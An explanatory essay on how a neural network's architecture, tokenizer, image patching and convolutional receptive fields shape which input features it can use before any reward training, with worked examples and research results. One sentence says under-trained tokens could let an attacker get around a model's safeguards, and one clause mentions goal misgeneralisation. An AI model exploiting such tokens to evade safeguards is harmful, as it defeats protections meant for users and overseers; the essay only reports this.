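# Can a neural network's architecture decide what it treats as salient before any reward is applied?

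## What architecture, salience and reward mean here

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives an image, a text or a sensor reading as a list of numbers and returns another list, which people use as a label, a next word or a movement. Its builders first choose its design, the architecture, and a training procedure then sets the weights from examples. Most attempts to shape how AI systems behave work through the examples, objectives or rewards used in training. But the architecture already constrains which features of the input (a colour, a shape, the position of a word) the finished system can respond to. How far it does so depends on what counts as responding to a feature and what counts as "before" a reward.

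### Weights, loss and gradient steps

The units of a network stand in layers, and each unit holds one number, its activation. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give the basic recipe. A unit multiplies each activation aⱼ from the layer before by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products together with a constant bᵢ, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ:

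aᵢ = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ)

They define the architecture as the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the pattern of connections. One of their examples has 26 input units, five hidden layers of 11 units and 2 output units. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 792 weights and 57 constants. Training changes those 849 numbers but not the number of layers or the number of units in each. In larger systems, architecture also includes how the input is converted to numbers and how much of it the network can hold in memory.

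Training begins from random weights. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones; a common choice is the squared difference, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises. One gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

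Here η is the learning rate, a small number. The procedure repeats this step many times, usually on small random batches of examples. No part of the procedure specifies colour or shape. A feature gains influence only if the input contains it, the connections pass it on, and using it lowers the loss.

### The stages of building a language model

Language models go through the same process in several rounds. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual order, and the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives figures for a real case in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six fully open models. For the largest of them the stages look like this:

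1. Input encoding. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 250,624.
2. Architecture. The team chose a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 61 layers and about 375 billion weights.
3. Random initial weights.
4. Pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of text, code and mathematics. Formally, the procedure raises the sum of log P(token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. A further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material follow, under the same objective.
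5. Fine-tuning. Developers continue training on demonstrations, such as instructions paired with good responses, because next-token prediction alone, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, does not ensure that a model follows instructions.
6. Reinforcement learning. The model acts, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

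Real projects can depart from this order. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on five copies of the model, one for each domain (search and tool use were two of them), merged the copies, and then did the last round of fine-tuning. The design can also change during training. Between pretraining and the end of stage four, the team lengthened the stretch of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and adjusted how it encodes position to match.

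### Two readings of "before any reward"

"Before any reward is applied" can mean after stage three, when the network has a design and random weights but has learned nothing, or it can mean after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. Both readings are fair because the next-token loss of pretraining is not a reward in the sense meant here, but they describe very different networks.

The influence of architecture can be separated from that of training data only in an untrained network. Even there, the starting weights also matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats the architecture and the scheme for drawing random weights as jointly making some input-output rules likelier than others, a bias that training may preserve or erase. But any pattern that recurs across many random draws of the weights cannot come from data, because the network has not yet been trained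 on any.

The largest pretrained K2 model had processed some 17 trillion tokens before its first reward, including instruction-following examples and records of software agents at work. A tendency found at that point could come from the architecture, the random initialization or the text, and researchers can't tell which by studying that model alone. They have to train different architectures on the same data. Four of the six K2 models share a single corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which makes such comparisons possible, but few developers publish enough for outsiders to try them.

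### Hard limits and default preferences

An invented example shows the two ways a network's design can matter. Someone trains a network to sort photographs of fruit into "apple" and "not apple". Every apple in the training images is red and round, and nothing else in them is red or round.

Suppose first that the network takes greyscale input. The standard conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A pure red pixel of strength 200 becomes 60, and so does a pure green pixel of strength 102. A red apple and a green apple of matching brightness therefore reach the first layer as the same list of numbers, and the network returns the same output for both, whatever its weights are. If the red apple were also darker than the green one, brightness could still reveal some of the colour difference.

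Now give the network all three colour values. Two simple rules fit the training images perfectly, and they part company only on fruit that the training set lacks:

| Image | Red means apple | Round means apple |
|---|---|---|
| Red, round apple (in training) | apple | apple |
| Yellow banana (in training) | not apple | not apple |
| Green apple (new) | not apple | apple |
| Red chilli (new) | apple | not apple |

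"Red and round", "red or round" and many other combinations also fit the examples, and colour input allows all of them. The design may still make gradient descent reach one rule sooner than another, which is a default preference. Training can strengthen, weaken or reverse that preference. For example, a few hundred correctly labelled green apples would increase the loss for the colour rule. But if the camera is greyscale, no number of labelled apples can restore the missing colour information.

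Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws the same distinction between what he calls restriction biases and soft inductive biases, and illustrates it with curve fitting. A curve limited to the powers x and x² can bend only one way, whatever the shape of the data. A curve with powers up to x¹⁵, and a penalty that grows with the power, will settle on a straight line if the points lie on one and will use the higher powers when the points can't be fitted well without them. In Wilson's tests the penalised curve did at least as well as the restricted one at every size of training set, and he argues that model builders should generally use soft biases instead of restrictions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, similarly observes that soft constraints affect what large networks learn more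 than hard limits do. If that holds widely, modern architectures mostly influence which features a network learns and only occasionally determine them.

### Why finite data do not settle the choice

The colour rule and the shape rule both fit the training images, so the choice between them must depend on something else, which is called inductive bias. Tom Mitchell, a pioneer of machine learning, defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the difficulty to David Hume's problem of how observed cases can justify conclusions about unobserved ones, and credits Mitchell with proving that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise.

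*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives an earlier example similar to the apple case. A learner must work out which blocks stay put on a table. It is shown a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour concludes that small blue blocks are stable, while one restricted to shape concludes that cubes are. When a small blue sphere is introduced, only the learner restricted to shape correctly predicts that it will roll off. If stability had depended on colour instead, the same restriction would have been a handicap.

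The point holds more generally. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) recounts that Wolpert showed in 1996 that every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen examples, averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems. Of all the labellings that agree with the training images, half put the green apple among the apples and half do not, so any guess about it is right in half of them. The usual objection, a fair one, is that some labellings are more common than others in the world, and that a bias towards simple rules helps a lot when the true rule is simple. This probably explains much of why neural networks work at all. It helps less with the fruit, because "red" and "round" are both short rules and the answer depends on what counts as simple for a given network.

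More data of the same kind would not help either, since a million red, round apples would not break the tie between colour and shape. Green apples would break it, but every apple might still have a stalk, or a supermarket shelf behind it, that the network could rely on instead. The standard check, testing on held-out images, misses the problem if those images come from the same source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times over, changing little more than the random seed that sets arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. The networks scored about equally on held-out data but diverged on tests built to expose which features they relied on. Since the architecture was the same each time, its inductive bias had evidently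 been too weak to determine which features the networks used. The same kind of tie can persist in reinforcement learning, where it can lead to goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit in new conditions of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Three tests of salience

The salience of a feature is the weight it has in what a system does. Three questions get at it, and they can have different answers for the same network:

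- Can the network represent the feature, under any setting of its weights?
- Can an outside observer read the feature from the network's internal activity before training?
- Does the output change when someone changes the feature and nothing else?

We can often answer the question about representation on paper, as with the greyscale apples, by taking two inputs that differ only in the feature and checking whether the design lets them produce different outputs.

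Researchers use linear decoding to read features from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and fed them pictures of shapes in various textures and colours. They recorded the activations in the upper layers and trained a single linear layer on them to identify the shape, texture or colour. The decoder has to be weak because a powerful one could compute the feature itself. When both networks had random weights, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, all above chance. Decoding colour from AlexNet's last convolutional layer was 100% accurate, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven classes. An untrained network can therefore preserve much of an image's content, and make some features easier to decode than others.

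Testing whether a feature affects the output requires an intervention. The simplest is to change only that feature of the input, for example by recolouring the apple green, and see whether the answer changes. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests on matched inputs contrastive evaluations. Researchers can also intervene inside the network by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another, which is called activation patching.

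A decoder can read features from a network that the network doesn't use to reach its answer. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify by texture, yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a decoder could identify shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy, against 65.6% for texture. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a network that counts objects in simple images. In the final layers, a decoder could read the total from the image patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, but patching those activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the decoder did poorly, but patching flipped the answer. The study used one model and 20 pairs of synthetic images, so it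 shows that decoding and patching can disagree, but not how often they do.

How one fits the decoder matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, decoded people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and then swapped the decoded component between people to see whether the predicted decade would follow. The decoder that fitted the data best had no effect: the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap at all. A decoder with a penalty on large weights fitted worse and brought the error down to 7.1. Their explanation is a short formula. Along each independent direction of activity the decoder's weight equals

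covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies has a divisor close to zero, so a small chance correlation earns it an enormous weight even if the network makes no use of it.

Intervening on an untrained network's input reveals little. Recolouring the apple changes the output numbers, but training has not yet tied those numbers to "apple" or to anything else. Apart from hard limits, all we can measure before training is how easily a feature can be read. Experiments on trained networks are needed to test whether this predicts the feature's later influence on behaviour.

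## How input is cut into tokens and image patches

How easily a network can detect a feature depends first on the input to its first layer. A language model's input is a list of token numbers, produced by a tokenizer that developers usually finish before they start training the model. The tokenizer determines, for example, whether the letter e in a word gets its own number or shares one with neighboring characters.

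### Byte-pair encoding on four words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Given the four-word corpus "low low lower lowest", it splits the words into letters, numbers the seven different letters in order of appearance (l = 0, o = 1, w = 2, e = 3, r = 4, s = 5, t = 6) and counts the neighbouring pairs inside words.

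| Round | Most frequent pair | New token | Corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o, 4 times | lo = 7 | lo·w, lo·w, lo·w·e·r, lo·w·e·s·t |
| 2 | lo + w, 4 times | low = 8 | low, low, low·e·r, low·e·s·t |
| 3 | low + e, twice | lowe = 9 | low, low, lowe·r, lowe·s·t |

In round 1, the pairs l + o and o + w are equally frequent, and the procedure takes whichever came first. The designer chooses the vocabulary size in advance. Here it is ten, so the merging stops after round 3. The corpus is now 8, 8, 9 4, 9 5 6, which is seven numbers instead of seventeen letters. New text goes through the same merges in the same order, so "slow" becomes 5 8 and "west" becomes 2 3 5 6.

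Real tokenizers mostly start from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, and have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Different tokenizers can split the same word differently. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in the Fuyu model and nine in early Llama models, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026).

Suppose someone asks a model with the ten-token vocabulary how many e's there are in "lowest". The model receives the word as 9 5 6, which doesn't include 3, the number for the letter e. The network uses each token number only to look up a row in a table of weights, which it passes to the next layer. In an untrained network the rows are random, so row 9 is no more like row 3 than like any other. A decoder trained on some of the rows could not work out which of the remaining ones stand for pieces containing an e. With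 images, by contrast, Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour from networks with random weights. A token number also doesn't indicate whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a document that the model is supposed to process.

### Hidden letters and lost pixels

This tokenization destroys no information. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn 9 5 6 back into "lowest", and *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states that any deterministic, reversible tokenization preserves the total entropy of a text. A network could answer the question about e's with a list of the letters in each token, which would show one e in token 9 and none in 5 or 6. Some setting of the weights implements that list, so tokenization doesn't make it impossible for a network to spell.

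The network has to learn each token's letters from indirect evidence, though, one token at a time. Trained models learn many of them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites earlier studies that decoded individual characters from trained token rows. One of those studies attributed this to the way tokenizers split related strings differently. In the toy vocabulary, for example, "west" exposes an e that "lowest" hides. Models can also recover words from characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary language models, when given single characters instead of their usual tokens, rebuilt representations of whole words internally and worked from those.

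Shrinking an image, however, can discard information. A common method replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with a single pixel of their average brightness. A block with brightnesses 200, 0, 0 and 200 becomes 100, and so does a block of four 100s. As with the greyscale apples, no training can teach a network to distinguish two images that differ only in such blocks.

### Digits grouped from the left or the right

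A model can do much worse at arithmetic because of how numbers are split into tokens, even when the split is reversible. GPT-3's tokenizer treated digits like any other text, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every string of one to three digits its own token. The tokenizer split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, whereas people place commas from the right. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared the two groupings on 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, using models from March 2023 and eight worked examples in each prompt.

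| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right, with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5, correct answers | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4, correct answers | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Grouping digits from the right puts the hundreds, tens and units together in the last token of both addends and the sum. Grouping them from the left leaves only the units in the last token of each addend, but the tens and units in the last token of the sum.

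Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests the gain didn't come from commas being familiar in written numbers. Extra symbols also give a model more computing steps, so Singh and Strouse tested separators that kept the left-hand grouping, and extra spaces around the plus sign. Neither recovered the accuracy. When the sum had more digits than either addend, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of left-grouped problems right. In nearly all the others, it got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token.

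GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy when the examples prompted it to copy out the problem with the digits grouped from the right before answering. So the model had access to the digits but couldn't reliably regroup and add them in one step. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. This suggests a default preference that scale and prompting could partly override.

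Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models use tokens of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that this choice changes the model's task. Given 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in a single pass through the network, while a model with one-digit tokens has to produce only the 5 and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes.

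This suggests that how the output is cut into tokens matters more than how the input is cut. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tested this by training small four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, with the same data and design but different number tokens, and then varying the input and output tokens separately. The effect came primarily from the output. Singh and Strouse's results with GPT-3.5 were less clear, since changing only the grouping of the answer helped less than rewriting the problem as well. But they varied where the groups begin, not how many digits a token holds, so the two results need not conflict.

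### Counting letters and finding them

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that "until recently" large language models could not tell how many r's there are in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that tokens hide the letters. The evidence supports this explanation better for failures to find a letter than for failures to count it.

Uzan and Pinter asked seven models questions such as how often s appears in "mississippi" and where the last n is in "cinnamon". GPT-4o, the best of the seven, counted correctly 89% of the time but found the last occurrence only 63% of the time; the averages for all seven models were 77% and 32%. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with correct counting (−0.05 on average). The correlation with the true count was stronger (−0.31), as models made more mistakes when the letter appeared more often. Models were also worse at finding a letter's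 first occurrence when the token containing it was longer. This correlation is modest (−0.23), but it is what one would expect if long tokens obscure the order of their letters.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included giving the length of a string. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more; with reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Longer words take more tokens, so word length probably explains part of this. The comparison with strings of random letters is more informative, because these break into shorter tokens (1.9 characters each, against 3.2 for English) but are less familiar. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, random strings should be harder, but they were easier in 23 of the 25 cases where accuracy differed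 significantly. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no significant difference.

Small models can still be very bad at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several older open models scored close to the chance rate of 33%, with Gemma and Qwen models mostly answering "1" whatever the word.

The best current models seem to have less trouble with characters. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four similar questions. Its strictest measure counts a group as solved only if a model answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 98.3% of the mathematical and symbolic groups, which include reversing and editing strings. The benchmark doesn't score letter counting separately, but a model with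 a general inability to handle characters would be unlikely to score that high. People also make mistakes on these tasks. On one question, three of four human testers left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score on those groups dropped to 57.2% at its low reasoning setting. Averaged over the 18 models, high reasoning effort added 26 points on string manipulation. I guess that reasoning in writing helps because a model can spell out words, putting each letter in its own token, and then work through the letters. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this, but it fits with the finding that copying out sums helped GPT-3.5.

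### Tokens that training barely touched

Token 7 in the ten-token vocabulary, "lo", was needed to build "low", but it does not occur in the finished corpus because a w follows every "lo". A network trained on that corpus never receives token 7 as input, so it never learns to interpret that token's row. If a user later types "lot", which becomes 7 6, the network has to use that row anyway.

The problem arises mostly because developers often fit the tokenizer on one corpus and train the model on another, so a string that was frequent in the first can be almost absent from the second. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls the resulting tokens "under-trained" and reserves "untrained" for those that clearly never occurred in training. Such tokens can trigger made-up or garbled output, and an attacker might use them to get around a model's safeguards by pushing it outside the conditions it was trained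 for. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text differently, without changing the model's weights.

These tokens are a rare case in which a network's untrained state can survive into the trained model. The vocabulary gave each token a row of embeddings, random initialization set the row's values, and neither the data nor any later reward could do much to change them.

### Bytes and learned chunks

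A more drastic solution is to drop the fixed vocabulary. A byte-level model receives "lowest" as 108 111 119 101 115 116, so the e appears as its own number, 101. But byte sequences are about four times as long as token sequences, so the part of a transformer that compares every position with the others does about sixteen times as much computation.

Designers therefore let the largest part of the network work on groups of bytes. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) places the boundaries according to how uncertain the next byte is. A long predictable stretch becomes one patch, and the network uses more computation where the text is harder to predict. Models of this design with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 4 trillion bytes, matched the performance of token-based models. H-Net, the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence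 Modeling* (2025), learns where to put the boundaries along with all its other weights, so training can change cuts that byte-pair encoding would fix in advance. An encoder reads the bytes, a chunking layer compresses them into fewer vectors for the main network, and a decoder expands the result again.

In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One used a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and the other used fixed groups of four bytes. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model assigns to each byte of the actual text, where lower is better. The token model scored 0.916 and the byte model 0.963. After equal fine-tuning on character questions from *CharBench*, the byte model scored 53.7% and the token model 40.0%. On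 a test of factual recall, the byte model scored 7.0% and the token model 16.5%. With only one run per model at one size, the results suggest that byte groups make letters easier to use but facts harder to learn from the same amount of text.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap in spelling. On CUTE, a test of manipulating words and letters, their byte model with 200 million parameters scored 99.2%, while a token model 15 times larger, with 3 billion parameters, scored 80.8%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the byte models do more computation on the same text and had two additional training aids. The token models predicted text better when both kinds used the same amount of computation, but the byte models did better when both had the same number of parameters.

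In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), byte models that write from left to right approached the efficiency of token models with more compute, but a larger penalty remained for byte models that fill in masked text. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) examined why tokens help by reproducing their effects one by one inside byte models. Processing more text per training step helped. So did information about where the pieces of a word begin and end, which the paper describes as a useful inductive bias.

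But a network can also learn that bias from data. When Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed, its middle layers repeatedly drew on a few positions near the ends of words. They then averaged the model's activations over short stretches of text in 7 of its 28 layers, without retraining, and its performance hardly changed. The same operation badly damaged a token model in almost every group of layers. The byte model had learned something like a division into words, though its architecture did not impose one.

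### Patches, resolution and visual errors

Transformers that process images usually cut them into square patches, which serve as tokens. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers, and the first layer multiplies every list by the same matrix of weights. Unlike a token number, this list contains the content of the patch, so a slightly redder patch gives slightly different numbers, even in an untrained network.

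Cutting an image into patches is reversible as long as the network keeps track of where each patch belongs, but the steps before and after the cutting can lose information. If the first layer turns a patch's 768 numbers into a shorter list, some differences between patches must vanish, though training influences which ones. Software also often shrinks an image before cutting it up. A photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels reduced to 224 × 224 keeps one pixel for every 239, so a printed letter ten pixels high becomes less than one pixel high, and later processing can't recover it. The same limit applies to the small frames that researchers give to maze-solving agents.

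Current models have more trouble with images than with text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers from the 18 models. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72%. Part of the 73% reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of them included an image. But the models also did worst on visual questions and best on mathematical and symbolic ones, the reverse of people.

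Extra reasoning helped much less with images as well. These are the average gains from high over low reasoning effort, on the strict measure that requires all sixteen attempts to succeed:

| Task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Manipulating sequences of text | 26.0 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Identifying colours | 4.9 |
| Following arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
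| Counting objects | 1.9 |

The study does not isolate architecture as the cause, so it can't establish that the results in the table differ because reasoning can recover hidden letters but not lost pixels. Kelly and colleagues compared finished commercial models, which differ in training data, size and fine-tuning as well as in how they encode images, and they did not vary patch size or resolution. A model may also have received enough image detail but never learned to use it.

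Some of their results suggest that a hard limit is not the whole explanation. Across all tasks, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. If the necessary detail had been missing from the input, the correct answers would have to be lucky guesses, which is possible for a small count but less plausible for a list of five colours. The other half came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and lost detail could still explain those failures. Testing this would require training the same network on the same images at several resolutions and patch sizes.

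## Receptive fields and shared filters in vision networks

The connections between a network's layers determine which pixels can affect the same unit. In a fully connected network, every pixel can affect every unit of the first layer. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each unit receives input from only a small window of the layer below, and units at different positions use the same weights.

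### One small filter at every position

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. For a single row of brightness values x and a filter of three weights, the output at position i is

yᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂ + b

A filter with b = 0 and weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the left pixel from the right pixel, so it responds where a dark area meets a bright one.

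| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Edge in the middle | 0 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 9 9 0 |
| Edge one pixel further left | 0 0 9 9 9 9 | 9 9 0 0 |

When the edge moves, the response moves with it. For images, the filter is a square, often 3 × 3, with separate weights for each colour. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. The next layer's filters then respond to patterns in those maps. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* describes AlexNet this way and notes that the primate visual system inspired the design.

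Weight sharing, which means using the same weights at every position in an image, greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. A layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3, applied to a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, has 32 × (3 × 3 × 3 + 1) = 896 adjustable parameters. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would have about 100 million.

Weight sharing also forces a convolutional layer to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image, apart from small effects at the border. If the network then averages each feature map over the whole image, as many CNNs do before their final layer, little information about position remains. If a fully connected layer follows instead, the network can learn to use position.

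### The receptive field

The receptive field of a unit is the area of the image that can affect its activation. It grows from layer to layer. If layer l has a filter k_l pixels wide and moves it s_l positions at a time (its stride), the field of its units has the width

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_(l−1)), with r₀ = 1

For three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1, this gives 1 + 2 = 3 pixels, then 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 + 2 = 7. Larger strides make the field grow faster, because moving one position in a later layer then corresponds to moving several pixels in the image. The table gives the field sizes for a small CNN with three blocks. Each block has a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 and a pooling layer with stride 2 that keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square.

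| Layer | Filter width | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| Pooling 3 | 2 | 4 | 22 |

A unit at the end of this network therefore covers 22 × 22 pixels, which is nearly half the area of a 32 × 32 image but only 1% of a 224 × 224 image. If two images are identical within that square, the unit has the same activation for both, whatever its weights are. A later layer can still combine units from different parts of the image. The formula gives only the largest area a unit can respond to, and after training it may respond mostly to the centre of that area.

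Brendel and Bethge (2019) built the limit into an entire classifier, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 ones. A 1 × 1 filter adds nothing to the receptive field, since k − 1 = 0. The network scores small patches of the image separately for each class and then averages the scores:

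score(class) = average over all patches of f(patch, class)

A BagNet gives identical scores to two images made up of the same patches in different arrangements, so it cannot use the overall outline of an animal, however long it trains. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, its top five guesses still included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet images. Local detail evidently predicts ImageNet labels very well. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether ordinary CNNs, whose last units can cover the whole image, also rely on local detail.

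### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

If convolution already makes some features prominent, a CNN with random weights might respond to images somewhat as a brain does. Researchers can test this by showing the same pictures to a network and to people or monkeys, then measuring how well the network's activations match or predict the recorded brain responses. Unlike decoding tests, such as those that found colour in random AlexNets, this comparison doesn't require the researcher to pick the features in advance.

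Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, reported that architecture contributed more than learned weights to AlexNet's resemblance to the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. A later study, *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, limits the claim to early visual processing and to sufficiently complex untrained CNNs.

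Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, compared untrained networks of several designs. The CNNs predicted visual responses in monkeys and humans better than the transformers and fully connected networks did. The CNNs improved when they had many more channels and used pooling to shrink the maps, while widening the other designs helped much less. One possible explanation is that each random filter responds to a different arbitrary pattern, and a large enough collection of them contains useful combinations. In a commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) make the fairly modest claim that structure alone "can help to explain" the networks' resemblance to the brain.

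*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) reports a stronger result from an evolutionary search that selected CNN designs for their similarity to the brain. The resulting networks scored higher than pretrained image classifiers, even with random weights. But the search used brain recordings to choose the designs, so data had influenced the networks' architecture even though no training had changed their weights.

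Convolution may not closely resemble what the brain does. xcorr's blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls weight sharing and feature maps crude approximations of the brain's layout.

### Do untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones?

Four 2026 papers by the independent researcher Nils Leutenegger show how fragile such comparisons can be. They concern V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, and use the small three-block CNN from the table above. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained the network on 32 × 32 pixel images and compared the trained and untrained versions with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 photographs. The analysis measures how much the network's responses to each pair of photographs differ, does the same for the brain responses,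 and correlates the two sets of differences. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. Both scores are low, but agreement between people was also low, at 0.051 when each person was compared with the average of the other two.

The untrained network's lead depended on image size. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found no clear difference when both networks processed the photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in training. The untrained network scored higher on larger images, mostly because the trained network's score fell. Two larger networks trained on 224 × 224 images also matched V1 best at low resolution, which counts against the obvious explanation that the fall came from a mismatch between training and test resolution.

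Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, originally claimed that two biologically inspired learning rules preserved the resemblance to V1 better than ordinary gradient training. A correction withdrew this central finding because the software had left some layers in training mode when testing those two rules, which hid the changes the study was meant to measure. With the error fixed, one of the two rules did worse than ordinary training.

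In the fourth paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced the untrained network's lead to how the analysis normalised the data. The earlier papers measured the difference between two response patterns as 1 minus their correlation. This measure can mislead when all patterns share a common profile, for example because some voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, give high readings throughout a session.

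If two photographs change the readings of three voxels by (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), the patterns are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1 and a distance of 2. Adding a common profile of (0, 10, 20) to both gives (1, 9, 20) and (−1, 11, 20), which have a correlation of 0.985 and a distance of only 0.015. In the real data, the distances that remained mostly reflected how strongly each photograph activated V1 overall, which depends on its contrast. The untrained network's distances reflected overall response strength even more than the trained network's did.

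When Leutenegger subtracted each voxel's average for the session, the untrained network's lead shrank from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network had no clear lead in any of 28 analyses that used the dataset's usual normalisation. When Leutenegger left the common profile in, the untrained network led by 0.116, as predicted, but removing the effect of response strength put it 0.009 behind. With a fitted linear readout, the trained network led in both datasets.

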